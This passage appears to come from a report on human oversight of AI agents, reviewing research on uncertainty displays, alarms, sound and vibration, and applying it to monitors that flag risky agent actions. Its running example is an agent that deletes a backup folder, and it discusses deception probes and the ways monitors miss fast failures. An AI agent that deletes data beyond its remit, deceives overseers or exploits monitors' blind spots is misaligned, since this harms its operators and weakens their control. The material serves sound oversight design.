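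The drivers sorted by urgency because people in the pilot studies had struggled with the terms "uncertainty" and "reliability". This change of wording probably affected the results. For size, lightness, saturation and sharpness, the drivers' order was the reverse of the one found in research on maps. Kunze and colleagues explain that uncertainty on a map means vague data, whereas in a car it means the driver may have to act. The same conflict can arise on an overseer's screen if one designer fades doubtful statements and another colours risky commands more strongly. Both conventions are natural, but an overseer who sees them together could read a faded command as safe.

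The sorting task was also easier than real monitoring. People saw all three levels side by side, while an overseer usually sees one colour at a time and has to remember the others. Purple is harder to recognise alone than to place between blue and red.

People with red-green colour blindness can confuse red with green and purple with blue. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for web pages, therefore forbid using colour as the only visual means of conveying information. A risk display needs a second cue for the same information. Kunze and colleagues left shape out of their test because shapes don't suggest an order, so a triangle and a circle would still need a legend. A short word or number next to the colour needs no legend, and it also helps people who can see the colours but have forgotten what purple means.

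### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A display could give an estimate for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Finer marking appears to help by showing where the problem is. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it does, with 192 people in the United States who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers a language model had written in advance. Four of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

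Everyone saw the same answer text, but each group of 48 people saw a different display. One group saw no uncertainty estimate. Another saw a single red bar for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw words shaded red according to the probability the model had assigned them, and could choose how improbable a word had to be before it was shaded.

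| Display | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Steps of reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Marking single words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the red words made people more likely to accept the model's answers but no better at spotting errors. None of the displays significantly changed the share of correct final answers.

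Whether extra agreement does harm depends on how often the model is right. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, the marked words would raise the share of correct final answers from about 79% to 84%. That would help someone who just wants good answers, but an overseer's job is to catch the model's errors, and they would let more of those through.

The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people without an estimate, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, the paper gives an odds ratio of 0.81 for searches, but the percentages imply about 0.63.

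Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. It showed scored arguments on both sides, so reading it may have felt like verification, even though every number came from the model that might be wrong. Skipping the checks didn't measurably lower accuracy here, perhaps because laypeople often failed to settle these questions even after searching. An engineer could settle the question on the company server by opening the folder, and so would lose much more by studying a diagram of the agent's reasoning instead.

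The single bar for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking. Both the bar and the diagram made people slightly less confident in their own answers.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of granularity, because the displays also differed in their graphics and in how uncertainty was measured. The word marks showed token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram showed percentages that the model had stated when asked. Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably argue that each level calls for its own method in practice, but another kind of word mark might still have had a different effect.

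Still, there are good reasons to expect trouble from fine marking. Shading a few words implicitly clears all the others. Suppose that each of 200 words has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. A display that shades words according to risk would leave the text almost white, yet the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} = 87\%.$$

A reader could see this from an estimate for the whole answer, but not from 200 separate pale marks. The same calculation applies to an agent that takes 200 steps.

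Some errors also don't correspond to any particular word in the text. When an agent deletes "db_old", the mistake may be that it never checked what the folder contained. A reader who scans for red words will miss that skipped check.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, suggests the opposite. Its system picks out specific points in a long answer that may be wrong, such as a date or a claimed connection between two events. It ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. The study compared this system with a simpler display that marked every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen people used both, and each time they had to make exactly five checks on an answer before handing it to an imagined teammate.

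With sentence labels, people wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that contained no error. With U-Lens they wasted 0.13, and they finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. They also judged the checked text correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with sentence labels, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The finer display in this case showed people where to look and what to do there, whereas the red words and the diagram left readers to decide what to do next. However, Mei and colleagues also made the five checks compulsory. Their study shows that ranked, specific marks can direct checks to the right places, but not whether people would have made those checks unprompted. The reasoning diagram seems to have discouraged unprompted checks.

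Six of the eighteen also worried that U-Lens broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Someone who reads this way could miss problems that the system left unmarked, including the most serious one.

### Text coloured by probe score

An AI agent can produce text faster than anyone can read it. To help people monitor this output, the LessWrong author strawberry calm has proposed colouring each token by its probe scores, with hue showing one probe's score and saturation another's. The design has not been tested, so the case for it rests on evidence from other displays.

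The rise in agreement seen in the medical experiment may not carry over to text coloured by a probe. The marks in that experiment showed token probabilities, while a probe is meant to detect a property such as deception or high stakes. Participants also read an answer and decided whether to accept it, whereas someone watching coloured text scroll past only has to notice when to stop and read.

The problem of unmarked text carries over, and may be worse. Someone who reads an answer with a few red words can still notice an error in the rest, but someone who watches only the colours sees only what the probes detect. An overeager agent that openly writes "deleting the old backup to free space" might not trigger a deception probe. If the display had no other probe, someone watching only the colours would miss the deletion.

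Using two probes helps with this if the designer assigns the colours carefully. One probe can set the hue, from blue for honest to red for deceptive, and the other the saturation, from grey for low stakes to vivid for high stakes. An honest but dangerous command then appears in vivid blue and a deceptive one in vivid red, while small talk stays grey whether or not it is honest. If hue showed the stakes and saturation showed deception, the honest but dangerous command would turn grey, because hue is invisible without saturation.

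Hue and saturation each worked well alone in the sorting task, but they may not work well together. Kunze and colleagues note that people can pick out a single feature such as hue at a glance, but that a second feature varying at the same time interferes unless both show the same information. With three levels of each, readers would have to tell nine colours apart in moving text. Using both features for one probe would be easier to see, and the second probe could be shown in a separate strip or as a number in the margin.

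Single tokens are probably also too small a unit. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens a day and a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, the viewer sees 100 stray specks of colour a day, much like the "visual noise" that some people in the medical experiment complained about. Colouring a whole command by its highest average score over several consecutive tokens would remove many of these specks and keep the mark on screen for longer. The display could then open the record at that command and show what to check, as U-Lens does, so that the viewer can read it while the agent waits.

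## Attention and workload when the estimate is always on screen

Overseers get information from coloured text, a needle or a percentage only while they look at it, and every look takes time from other work. Suppose the gauge for the agent on the company server turns red when the agent writes a delete command, and the agent runs the command five seconds later. An engineer who glances at the gauge once a minute has about a one in twelve chance of seeing the red in time. To be sure of seeing it, they would have to look every five seconds. At one second a look, that would take a fifth of their working day, and nearly every look would show a risk close to zero.

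Problems that last longer take much less attention to catch. An agent that struggles for forty steps, at about seven seconds a step, may keep the gauge high for several minutes, so one glance a minute is enough to notice.

Monitoring also takes more attention as the number of agents grows, even when nothing goes wrong. Checking 50 gauges for one second each takes 50 seconds. An overseer who did this continuously would have no time for anything else and would still miss nine out of ten five-second warnings, unless the change of colour caught their eye.

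The closest measurements of this burden come from driving simulators. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself while the person behind the wheel does something else, and it issues a takeover request when it can't handle a situation. The driver is much like an overseer with an agent on one screen and other work on another. But drivers can see the road as soon as they look up, whereas the overseer has to open a log and read it. An agent can also usually pause until the overseer responds, unlike a car moving at 70 miles an hour.

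### Drivers with an uncertainty display

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a running estimate of how well the car could cope, shown as a column of seven bars in the instrument cluster. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that these drivers could look away from the road for longer than drivers without the bars, and still took over from the car faster.

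This is the best result we could hope for from a continuous display. Drivers without the bars presumably kept watching the road because they had no other way of knowing when the car was in difficulty, while those with the bars could see when they were free to look away. But the benefit depends on how accurate the estimate is. An overseer who relaxed whenever CURA's reading was low would also relax during the quick failures that it tends to miss.

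Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simpler signal, a face that looked uncertain and gestured with its hands when the situation was unclear. Two groups of drivers did other tasks while the car drove, and only one group had the symbol. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also seemed to know more about the car's limits. The symbol either appeared or didn't, so drivers evidently don't need a finely graded estimate to take over more safely.

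Drivers trusted the car more with Beller's symbol and less with Helldin's bars, yet both displays helped, so average trust is a poor measure of whether a display works. A better test is whether trust rises and falls with the system's actual ability, which Kunze and colleagues measured with their own display.

One study tested a display that showed an animated heartbeat with a number beside it, rising from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, which interferes with the car's sensors. The screen also turned red for half a second at each increase. Thirty-four people, some with the display and some without, spent 20 minutes on a simulated motorway while solving visual search puzzles on a tablet. Near the end, the car approached a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before the collision.

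| During the takeover | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |

Drivers with the display kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply. The difference in reaction time could have been due to chance, so the advantage probably came from knowing what was around them before the request. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked about the traffic, those with the display gave more correct answers.

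Drivers with the display also had better calibrated trust. They trusted the car less as the fog thickened, while the other drivers' trust ratings didn't vary with the fog, although they could see it through the windscreen. A display can apparently help even when it shows something people can already see, by connecting that information to what the system can do. An engineer might similarly read the name "db_old" in a log without seeing it as a reason to worry about the agent.

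### The price of watching the gauge

In the 80 seconds before the takeover request, drivers in the heartbeat group spent about 12% of their time looking at the display. The first 40 seconds were clear and the last 40 were foggy. When the fog came, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, the share on the display rose by seven, and the share on the tablet fell by 22. The other drivers did not significantly change where they looked.

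If the 12% is an average over both periods, drivers spent about 8% of the clear period looking at a heartbeat that stayed at its minimum. They also solved fewer puzzles than the other drivers, even when uncertainty was lowest. Across all drivers, one more glance every ten seconds at the road or the instruments was associated with about two fewer puzzles solved per minute. This is only a correlation, but it gives a rough idea of how much glances interfere with another visual task.

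The evidence on workload is thinner than the paper's abstract suggests. In the workload questionnaire, only the effort rating differed significantly between the groups, although that difference was large. Participants particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes. *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, Helldin's thesis, also warns that showing how a system reasons and performs may raise workload and slow decisions. But *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes an experiment in which information about a ship's automated reasoning affected 34 navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. Showing more information therefore doesn't always increase workload, but a gauge that people must keep checking probably adds effort.

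People may also stop checking an estimate that is always on screen. Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020), in *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations*, describe an earlier experiment in which some drivers didn't notice changes in a coloured reliability bar. In their own experiment, 32 people saw an estimate of how long the car would keep driving itself, with and without a symbol showing the confidence level. The symbol did not significantly affect usability, frustration, trust or acceptance, and most people preferred the screen without it. An uncertain time estimate matters much less than an imminent deletion, but even a small symbol adds clutter when people can't use it to make a decision.

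The heartbeat study also tested the display under easy conditions. The reading stayed at its maximum for 40 seconds before the only failure, so a driver who looked up just twice a minute would still have seen it. An overseer would get no such warning from an agent that deletes a folder one step after finding it. Kunze and colleagues saw the need for constant glances as the main drawback, and later tested displays in peripheral vision.

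### When the other task is more interesting

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) had people watch short documentaries, which are harder to put down than search puzzles. In a simulator, 215 participants rode through 14 minutes of filmed traffic while the documentaries played on a see-through display in front of the road. Eighteen experts had rated the drive moment by moment, and the study used their ratings as the car's uncertainty estimate.

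The experiment compared four groups. The first saw only the documentaries. The second also saw bars on either side of the picture that grew and changed from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. The third saw the words "check environment" in place of the picture whenever uncertainty passed a fixed threshold, while the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

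The table shows the average number of seconds people spent looking at the video area. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Display | Whole drive | Low or medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 | 430 | 44 |
| Bars | 512 | 465 | 46 |
| Interruptions | 376 | 352 | 25 |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 | 332 | 23 |

The bars alone did not get people to look up from the video. People with the bars spent slightly more time watching it than people without them, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Even while the bars were red, they watched for about as long as people who had no bars. The bars were right beside the picture, so their position is unlikely to be the reason.

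Interruptions reduced viewing by 97 seconds, or by 119 when combined with the bars. Only about a fifth of this reduction came while the picture was gone. The rest came while the documentary was playing normally, because people kept looking up at the road on their own. Gerber and colleagues call these looks "echoes" of the interruptions. If overseers behave the same way, an occasional interruption could improve their monitoring for some time afterwards.

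Adding bars to the interruptions reduced viewing by another 22 seconds, which was far from significant. Gerber and colleagues nevertheless argue that the bars prepared people for the interruption, since the group with both seemed to turn to hazards sooner. The first author made that observation by repeatedly watching the gaze recordings, which showed the displays, so he knew which group he was watching. The idea is plausible but still needs a proper test.

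The interruptions didn't significantly affect how usable people found the system or how much they remembered of the documentaries, but they also didn't significantly improve detection of the special road signs that participants had to report. Looking at the road more often is encouraging, but nobody had to take over the car, so this study can't show that it would have prevented an accident. Some people may also have looked at the road through the video, which was partly transparent.

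The heartbeat display changed what people did, but the bars did not. One likely reason is that the heartbeat's red flash was a small interruption. The drivers in the heartbeat experiment had also practised emergency manoeuvres for at least half an hour, which probably gave them a better reason to take a high reading seriously.

### Alarms during heavy work

An alert that interrupts overseers saves them from watching a gauge, but they still have to decide whether to respond. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, tested how this decision changes when people are busy. Thirty students did a target-tracking task and managed a system of pumps. During the first and last quarters of each half-hour session, they tracked by hand and pumps failed at random. During the middle half, an autopilot did the tracking and no pumps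 failed.

Meanwhile, a second monitor, at a right angle to the first, raised 100 alarms about two engines, one every 18 seconds on average. Only 18 were true. Students could press a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure, then reset the engines or cancel the alarm. Each student used a binary alarm in one session and a two-level alarm in the other. Both raised the same number of alarms, but the two-level version showed 16 of them as "DANGER" in red, and 14 of those were true. It showed the other 84 as "WARNING" in yellow, and four of those were true. The students knew how often each type of alarm was true.

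| Alarms checked per session | Binary | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms, of 18 | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms, of 82 | 44 | 22 |

With two levels, students checked half as many false alarms and more of the true ones. Under the scoring rules, an alarm was worth checking if it had more than a one in seven (about 14%) chance of being true. Each binary alarm had an 18% chance, so all of them were worth checking, but students checked only about half.

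A heavy workload cut the share of alarms that students checked from 51% to 40%, averaged over both systems. It also widened the gap between the systems in how many true alarms students checked, as expected if grading helps most when there isn't time to check everything. Bustamante's 2005 thesis, *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, appears to cover the same experiment. It reports that students with two levels were better at separating true from false alarms and at looking after the engines.

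In the chemical plant, by contrast, people who could inspect containers checked almost every binary alarm. The plant's alarms were true more often, and checking them didn't require turning to another monitor. The engine experiment is closer to supervising agents in that most alerts are false and the overseer has to leave other work to check them. But its red alarms were right 88% of the time, compared with one in nine on the company server, so a busy engineer would have less reason to answer the server's alarms.

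### How many alerts one person can review

Even an overseer who is willing to check every alert may not have time. The review time that a group of agents needs each hour, in minutes, is

$$T = \frac{N \times a \times f \times t}{60},$$

where N is the number of agents, a the actions each takes per hour, f the share of actions flagged and t the seconds needed for one review. With 50 agents taking 20 actions an hour, 5% of actions flagged and 90 seconds per review, this comes to

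$$\frac{50 \times 20 \times 0.05 \times 90}{60} = 75 \text{ minutes.}$$

Each hour brings 15 minutes more review work than the overseer can finish, so 80 alerts remain unread after eight hours. An overseer who wants to spend half of each hour on reviews has time for 20 alerts an hour, so the monitor can flag only 2% of actions. Halving the time per review would double that to 4%, which is a good reason to show overseers exactly what to check.

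At 4% and 90 seconds per review, the overseer would have just enough time on paper, but alerts don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and every review takes the same time, the average wait before a review starts is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{t\,\rho}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where ρ is the share of the hour that reviews take up. The formula assumes that the overseer drops other work as soon as an alert arrives.

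| Actions flagged | Reviews per hour | Review time per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 min | 15 s |
| 2% | 20 | 30 min | 45 s |
| 3% | 30 | 45 min | 2 min 15 s |
| 3.8% | 38 | 57 min | 14 min |
| 5% | 50 | 75 min | keeps growing |

The wait for review increases sharply as reviews take up more of the overseer's hour, so a schedule that looks efficient is dangerous. Agents lose time if they pause for review, but the review may come too late if they carry on.

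Half an hour of reviews also disrupts more than half an hour of the day. Twenty alerts an hour would interrupt the overseer every three minutes, leaving little uninterrupted time for anything else. The overseer could review the alerts in two batches, but most would then wait much longer than 45 seconds.

### Designing for scarce attention

A display can interrupt the overseer less often by combining a quiet gauge with an alert for only the highest readings. Suppose the agents have the same monitor as the company server and the same rate of dangerous actions, one in 1,000. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, the two highest-scoring actions each hour will include about half of the dangerous ones. The display could interrupt for these and pause the agent. The 18 next-highest would include about another third, and could wait in a list until the overseer had time. Limiting interruptions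 to two an hour also reduces the risk of fatigue from frequent approval prompts.

The order of the list matters a great deal. At the server's original threshold, the monitor flags about 51 of the group's 1,000 actions each hour. The table compares picking alerts at random with starting from the highest score, assuming the overseer recognises every dangerous action they review.

| Order of review | Review time per hour | Dangerous actions found |
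|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 min | 35% |
| Random | 60 min | 71% |
| Highest score first | 30 min | 80% |
| Highest score first | 60 min | 88% |

An overseer finds more in half an hour with a sorted list than in a full hour with an unsorted one. A second half-hour with the sorted list adds only eight percentage points, so the overseer could reasonably spend it on other work unless the stakes are very high.

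If the monitor can estimate expected loss, the list should rank alerts by that rather than by probability, so that a small chance of losing the customer database ranks above a large chance of losing a scratch file. The list also needs a rule for alerts at the bottom, which could otherwise wait all day while new ones are placed above them.

### Highlighting that follows the eyes

A display could also account for what the overseer already knows. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, are developing this idea for a person supervising four delivery drones. The screen has eight icons for each drone, showing readings such as battery level, speed and whether the rotors work. A learning program selects which of the 32 icons to highlight, based on the drones' actual state and an estimate of what the overseer believes about it.

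To maintain that estimate, the program uses a model of where people look. Each time the simulated overseer looks at an icon, the program assumes that they have learned its current value. Their knowledge of the other icons goes out of date as the readings change. At each step, the program receives a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i w_i \,|\text{actual}_i - \text{believed}_i| \;+\; 500 \times (\text{icons highlighted})$$

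The weight w reflects how important a reading is. It is 100 for a rotor, which is either on (1) or off (0), but only 1 for the distance to the drone's destination. If a rotor fails and the overseer still believes it works, each step adds 100 points to the penalty. Highlighting the icon for one step adds 500, so it lowers the total only if it prevents more than five steps of that mistaken belief. Training the program to keep its total penalty low should therefore produce few highlights, mostly for important changes that the overseer would otherwise overlook.

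In one simulated case, a drone faced dangerous wind just as a failed rotor started working again. The program highlighted only the rotor. The simulated overseer looked at the wind reading anyway and then at the rotor, and the program removed the highlight. A fixed rule that highlighted every critical reading for five seconds would have highlighted the wind reading too, although the overseer didn't need the help.

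These findings are preliminary. Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested the program with people, and their comparison with fixed rules relies on selected examples rather than measured performance. In some critical situations, the program highlighted nothing when a highlight would probably have helped.

The method also has two weaknesses that better training may not remove. It assumes that overseers understand whatever they look at, so it could remove the warning about a hazard that the overseer saw but didn't understand. The program also gains nothing from a highlight if the gaze model predicts that the overseer won't look at it. A version trained on a particular overseer's habits could therefore learn to give the fewest warnings to someone who often ignores them.

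A display for a coding agent could record whether the engineer has opened the file or log entry behind an alert. This is better evidence of checking than a glance, so the display may not need eye tracking. Once the engineer has opened the file or entry, the display could move the alert down the list but keep the agent paused until the engineer has made a decision.

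## Sound, vibration and light at the edge of vision

Overseers have to look at gauges, highlighted icons and coloured text to notice them, and they are usually looking at other work. An engineer who is reading email can still hear a sound, and one who is wearing headphones can feel a watch buzz. But neither signal can convey much detail. An engineer can't learn from a beep that the agent is about to delete "db_old", or why that folder might be a backup.

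*Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) reports that vision takes in the most information, hearing less and touch the least, but that people perceive touch the fastest. The table adds some practical limits.

| Signal | Reaches someone looking elsewhere | Can stay on all day | Detail it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or graphics | No | Yes | The command, the folder and the reason for concern |
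| Light at the edge of vision | Often, if it moves or flashes | Yes | A few levels |
| Sound | Yes, and everyone else in the room | Hardly | A few distinct signals or a short spoken message |
| Vibration | Yes, while it touches the body | Hardly | A few patterns |

The eye sees sharply only in about two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Outside that area people can't read, but they notice movement well. According to Kunze, people can shift their attention by up to about four degrees without moving their eyes and up to about 20 degrees without turning their head. A warning light for the engineer therefore belongs on the edge of the screen they work on, not on a second screen off to the side.

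Speech carries more detail than a beep, as in the spoken alarm of 1988, but it is gone once spoken. *Mixing Modes* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) tested two prototypes that combined speech, text and charts to show 20 people an uncertain temperature forecast, which they used to decide whether to salt the roads. The voice slowed down on words such as "might". Most people relied on the chart for the decision and used the speech and text as supplements. For each prototype, at least 11 of the 20 complained of too many elements. A signal to another sense can add to the clutter if it only repeats what is on the screen.

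### Why the level and the alarm need separate signals

A single signal, such as a hum that rises in pitch with the agent's risk, would probably not work for both background monitoring and urgent warnings. Suppose the pitch climbs by an octave over 20 minutes as the agent works its way towards the backups. The pitch would rise by one semitone, the smallest step on a piano, every 100 seconds, and an engineer busy with something else would probably miss it. A hum loud enough to force attention would be unbearable during the many hours when nothing is wrong.

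The level needs a smoothed score from the monitor, while an alarm about an irreversible action needs the unsmoothed score of the single command.

Kunze's design for an automated car uses separate signals for the level of uncertainty and for increases in it. A strip of lights on top of the centre console shows the level by its colour and by how much of it is lit. Pulses of light and vibrations in the seat mark changes to a higher level. If the driver has to take over, the instrument panel flashes red and the car makes a sound.

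Five experts in interface design reviewed the first version. One said the seat should vibrate only at the highest level, when the driver has to act. Another said drivers might forget what the colours meant. Both gave their objection the highest severity score. A third said the display gave no sign that it was working. Kunze turned the strip off at the lowest level, so that drivers had one less thing to watch, and added small lamps to show that the display was on. An overseer also needs such a lamp, because a dark strip could mean either that the agent is safe or that the monitor has crashed.

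### A light strip and a vibrating seat

Kunze compared the revised design with the heartbeat gauge from his earlier study. That gauge is in the instrument panel and takes effort to use because drivers have to keep checking it. Twenty-four people rode along a foggy simulated motorway for 20 minutes with each display while solving search puzzles on a tablet. Each drive included one emergency takeover like the one in the earlier study.

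| | Heartbeat gauge | Light strip and seat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look at the road after uncertainty rose from its lowest level | 7.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Time spent looking at the display, highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Time spent looking at the road, highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |

All four differences were statistically significant. People also found the light strip and seat less mentally demanding and less frustrating, and 20 of the 24 preferred them. One participant had looked at the gauge more often because they weren't confident they would notice when its number changed. However, people did not solve significantly more puzzles with the light strip and seat.

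The experiment doesn't show which part of the design helped. The strip was closer to the tablet than the gauge was, used colour instead of a number, pulsed, and came with a vibrating seat. Kunze did not test the light and the vibration separately. The pulses and vibrations are the more likely cause, because being close to where people were looking was not enough to make the bars that Gerber and colleagues placed beside a documentary effective. However, people watching a documentary may also be harder to distract.

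At these average speeds, an overseer whose agent runs a delete command five seconds after writing it would look up in time with the light strip but not with the gauge. Response times varied a lot, though, and the standard deviation for the light strip was 2.7 seconds, as large as the average. The overseer also needs time to decide what to do after looking up, so the software still has to hold the command.

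Peintner, Manger and Riener (2023) compared visual, sound and vibration displays in *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving*. In a virtual-reality simulator, 34 people received information about how confident the car was in critical traffic situations through one of these displays, and another condition left the information out. Peintner and colleagues report that the sound and the vibration improved user experience, trust and perceived safety. People also spent less time on their other task in critical situations when they received the information.

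These results are consistent with Kunze's, but people can feel safer without being safer, and a car that displays low confidence may not deserve more trust. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that people accept sound and vibration than that these signals help them supervise better.

### Making a sound as urgent as the danger

A designer who uses sound must decide how alarming to make it. In *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*, Hellier and Edworthy describe the well-established aim of *urgency mapping*, which is to make warnings sound more urgent when the situation is more urgent. If two alarms go off together, the listener will probably deal with the more urgent-sounding one first, so a frantic sound for a trivial problem can delay the response to a serious one. It can also cause the cry-wolf effect. In *Modeling the perceived urgency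 of multitone signals*, Haas and Edworthy (1995) report a serious mismatch in some settings between how urgent warnings sound and how urgent the situation is.

Researchers can measure how much a change in a sound alters its perceived urgency. Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, had 12 students rate sounds made of short pulses, from 0 for the least urgent sound imaginable to 100 for the most urgent. The ratings closely followed a power law,

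$$S = k\,O^m,$$

where S is the perceived urgency, O is the physical quantity that changes, and k and m are constants fitted to the ratings. The exponent m determines how strongly urgency responds. If m were 1, doubling O would double the urgency. All three exponents were below 1, so each further increase adds less.

| What changes | Fitted formula | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to double urgency |
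|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions of a two-note unit, n | 22.13 × n^0.69 | +61% | 2.7 times |
| Speed, v, in pulses per 2.5 seconds | 18.32 × v^0.61 | +53% | 3.1 times |
| Length, L, in milliseconds | 1.65 × L^0.49 | +40% | 4.1 times |

More repetitions also made the sound longer, so the result in the first row is partly due to length. In another experiment, Hellier and Edworthy kept the length about the same and fitted in more repetitions by speeding up the pulses. The students ranked these sounds even more consistently. A designer can therefore make an alert sound much more urgent without making it longer.

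Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in *Improving auditory warning design*, applied the same law to speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity, which is how far a sound's overtones depart from the regular spacing that makes a note sound clean. For three of these features, they calculated how large a change produces one equal step in urgency. They then combined the steps in new sounds and predicted how listeners would rank them by urgency, and the predictions correlated highly with the actual rankings. Even with the steps equalised, some features contributed more to urgency than others, so a designer can't freely trade a step in one for a step in another. The earlier work by Hellier and Edworthy had found that a higher pitch sounds more urgent.

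Loudness was not among the four features, but a Virginia Tech study, *The perceived urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals* (1993), treats it as another influence on both urgency and how fast people detect a warning. The study tested signals at 65 and 79 decibels. In practice, loudness can't vary much, because the quietest alert has to be audible above the noise of the room, and a very loud one startles people and stops them from talking just when they need to. Speed, pitch and repetition are better for expressing urgency, so loudness is best used to make sure people hear the alert.

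These ratings come from people in a laboratory with no other task to do. They show which sounds seem urgent, but not whether busy people respond to them faster or better.

### Alarm sounds for a spacecraft

The Space Shuttle had a graded set of alarms. The mildest was a silent arrow on the screen beside any reading that went out of limits. A caution added a steady one-second tone, and a warning used two alternating tones. In an emergency, a siren signaled smoke and a klaxon signaled loss of cabin pressure. Begault, Godfroy and colleagues write in *Caution and Warning Alarm Design and Evaluation for NASA CEV Auditory Displays* that such sounds announce that something has changed, direct the crew to a particular display and convey how quickly the crew should respond. The details appear on the screen. One weakness of the Shuttle's alarms was that they could all sound at once.

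Begault and colleagues asked 13 people, none of them crew members, to rate the Shuttle's sounds and newly designed alternatives against recorded spacecraft noise. The scale ran from 1 (very unsuitable) to 5 (very suitable).

| Alarm | Shuttle sound | Best-rated new sound |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Warning | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Smoke or fire | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Loss of cabin pressure | 3.6 | 3.6 |

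The mildest sound was the hardest to get right. Redesign improved it more than the other sounds, but even the best new version scored barely above neutral. This matters for overseeing agents, where most alerts would be mild. No sound averaged more than 3.6, and Begault and colleagues concluded that designers should explore new possibilities.

Listeners' comments suggested that they judged the sounds partly by how they thought such an alarm should sound, and by associations such as an airliner's seat-belt chime. A coding agent's alert that resembles the sound of a new chat message would have the wrong association. Removing the frequencies above 3 kHz, roughly as a telephone line does, made no significant difference to the ratings, so an alert may remain suitable when an overseer hears it through a cheap headset.

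### What uncertainty sounds like

An urgent sound and an uncertain one may be quite different. In *Sounds Uncertain*, Dutt, Vriend and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to use sliders to make two sounds for a temperature chart. One was meant to feel neutral, for past measurements, and the other to feel uncertain, for forecasts up to 2100.

Some of the uncertain sounds wavered, usually because people made the volume rise and fall, and several people wanted more wavering where the forecast was less certain. The other ten were ominous, often with a deep pitch that people associated with horror films. Most neutral sounds were plain and clear, and a few were relaxing. People used white noise for both uncertain and neutral sounds, since one person heard it as a "fog of uncertainty" and another as rain.

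The deep, ominous sounds conflict with urgency mapping, in which a higher pitch means more urgency. An alert that became deeper as the monitor grew less certain could sound less urgent just when the overseer should check. Some of the visual features that Kunze and colleagues tested had the same conflict. For an alert that requires a response, the findings on urgency are safer to follow. Wavering might suit an optional sound that an engineer plays while reading the agent's record, but Dutt and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, and nobody in their study had to interpret another person's sound or use it to make a decision.

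### An illustration for the disk-clearing agent

None of these experiments involved people supervising a language-model agent. The evidence for using sound or touch with such agents comes from drivers and from people rating sounds, so the following scheme only illustrates how the results might apply to the agent on the company server. It uses the middle and high thresholds from the server example, and the engineer should review any action that reaches the middle one.

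| Risk of the action | Light strip | Sound | Screen | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the middle threshold | Changes slowly from off to blue | None | Nothing new | Continues |
| Between the thresholds | Purple, with one pulse | One pair of notes, 0.4 s | New entry in the review list | Continues |
| Above the high threshold | Red, pulsing until the engineer responds | Three pairs of notes, 1.2 s | The command, the folder and the reason for concern | Waits before running the command |

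The blue light follows the smoothed score, and everything else depends on the score of the single command. When the risk falls, the light fades and no sound plays. A small lamp on the strip shows that the monitor is running. The lit part of the strip grows with each level so that an engineer who can't tell the colours apart can still read it.

Hellier and Edworthy's formula predicts an urgency of about 22 out of 100 for one pair of notes and about 47 for three pairs. The second sound should therefore seem about twice as urgent, although an action above the high threshold is about 20 times as likely to be dangerous as one between the thresholds. Sounds can't reproduce a ratio that large within a comfortable range, but they can put the levels in the right order.

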